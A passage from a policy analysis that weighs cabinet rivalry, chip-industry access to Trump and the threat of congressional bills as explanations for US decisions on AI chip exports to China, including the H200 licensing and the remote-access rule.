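Cabinet rivalry explains less about the sales to China. Advisers disagreed about how much to sell, but Trump made the final choice on the H200 and announced it himself. Rivalry also does not explain the timing of the Megaspeed listing, since the departments had argued for about a year and BIS acted only after the scandal over Huang. It therefore explains delays and who wrote the rules well, but not the president's own decisions.

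#### Industry influence

Chip companies won on the AI Diffusion Rule and the H200 but lost on the 2022 chip rule and the remote-access rule. The June order went against Anthropic, too.

Industry influence explains policy best when understood as access to Trump. Nvidia won its largest victories on the questions Trump decided himself, although he also had his own reasons for those decisions.

#### The threat of a bill

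Congress may have influenced several decisions without voting on them. House members asked for limits on the H20 before the government imposed them. BIS put a weaker form of the GAIN AI Act into its H200 rule. In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access while Congress was considering bills on the same subject.

Trump may also have delayed the H200 announcement until the GAIN AI Act was out of the defense bill, though his recent meeting with Huang explains the timing just as well.

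The licenses of early 2026 are the strongest evidence against this explanation. A House committee approved the OVERWATCH bill in January, yet BIS had licensed nearly 900,000 chips for China by May. If the threat of legislation mattered, it should have made officials more cautious, unless they thought that Trump could veto the bill or that it would never pass.

Counting votes misses Congress's influence when a president acts to forestall a bill. Suppose Congress would have passed a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, but the administration issued its own rule first to keep control of the details. The table would have "No" in the column for votes, just as it would if Congress had no influence. Political scientists call this the problem of anticipated reactions, and it weakens any argument that relies on how rarely Congress votes.

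Drafts and emails could help show whether Congress influenced the decision. If officials wrote that they needed a rule before the defense bill reached a vote, Congress did influence it. If they had settled the terms before any bill looked likely to pass, Congress probably did not. The drafting records of the remote-access rule would be especially useful, because the White House was working on OVERWATCH at about the same time.

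The fate of the bills can also provide evidence. If negotiators drop the chip provisions from the defense act and BIS then weakens its remote-access rule, BIS was probably keeping the rule because of the threat of legislation. If BIS keeps the rule without that threat, the administration probably wanted it anyway. If Congress enacts a ban on advanced chip sales that Trump has opposed, the version of executive primacy tested here will be false for those chips.
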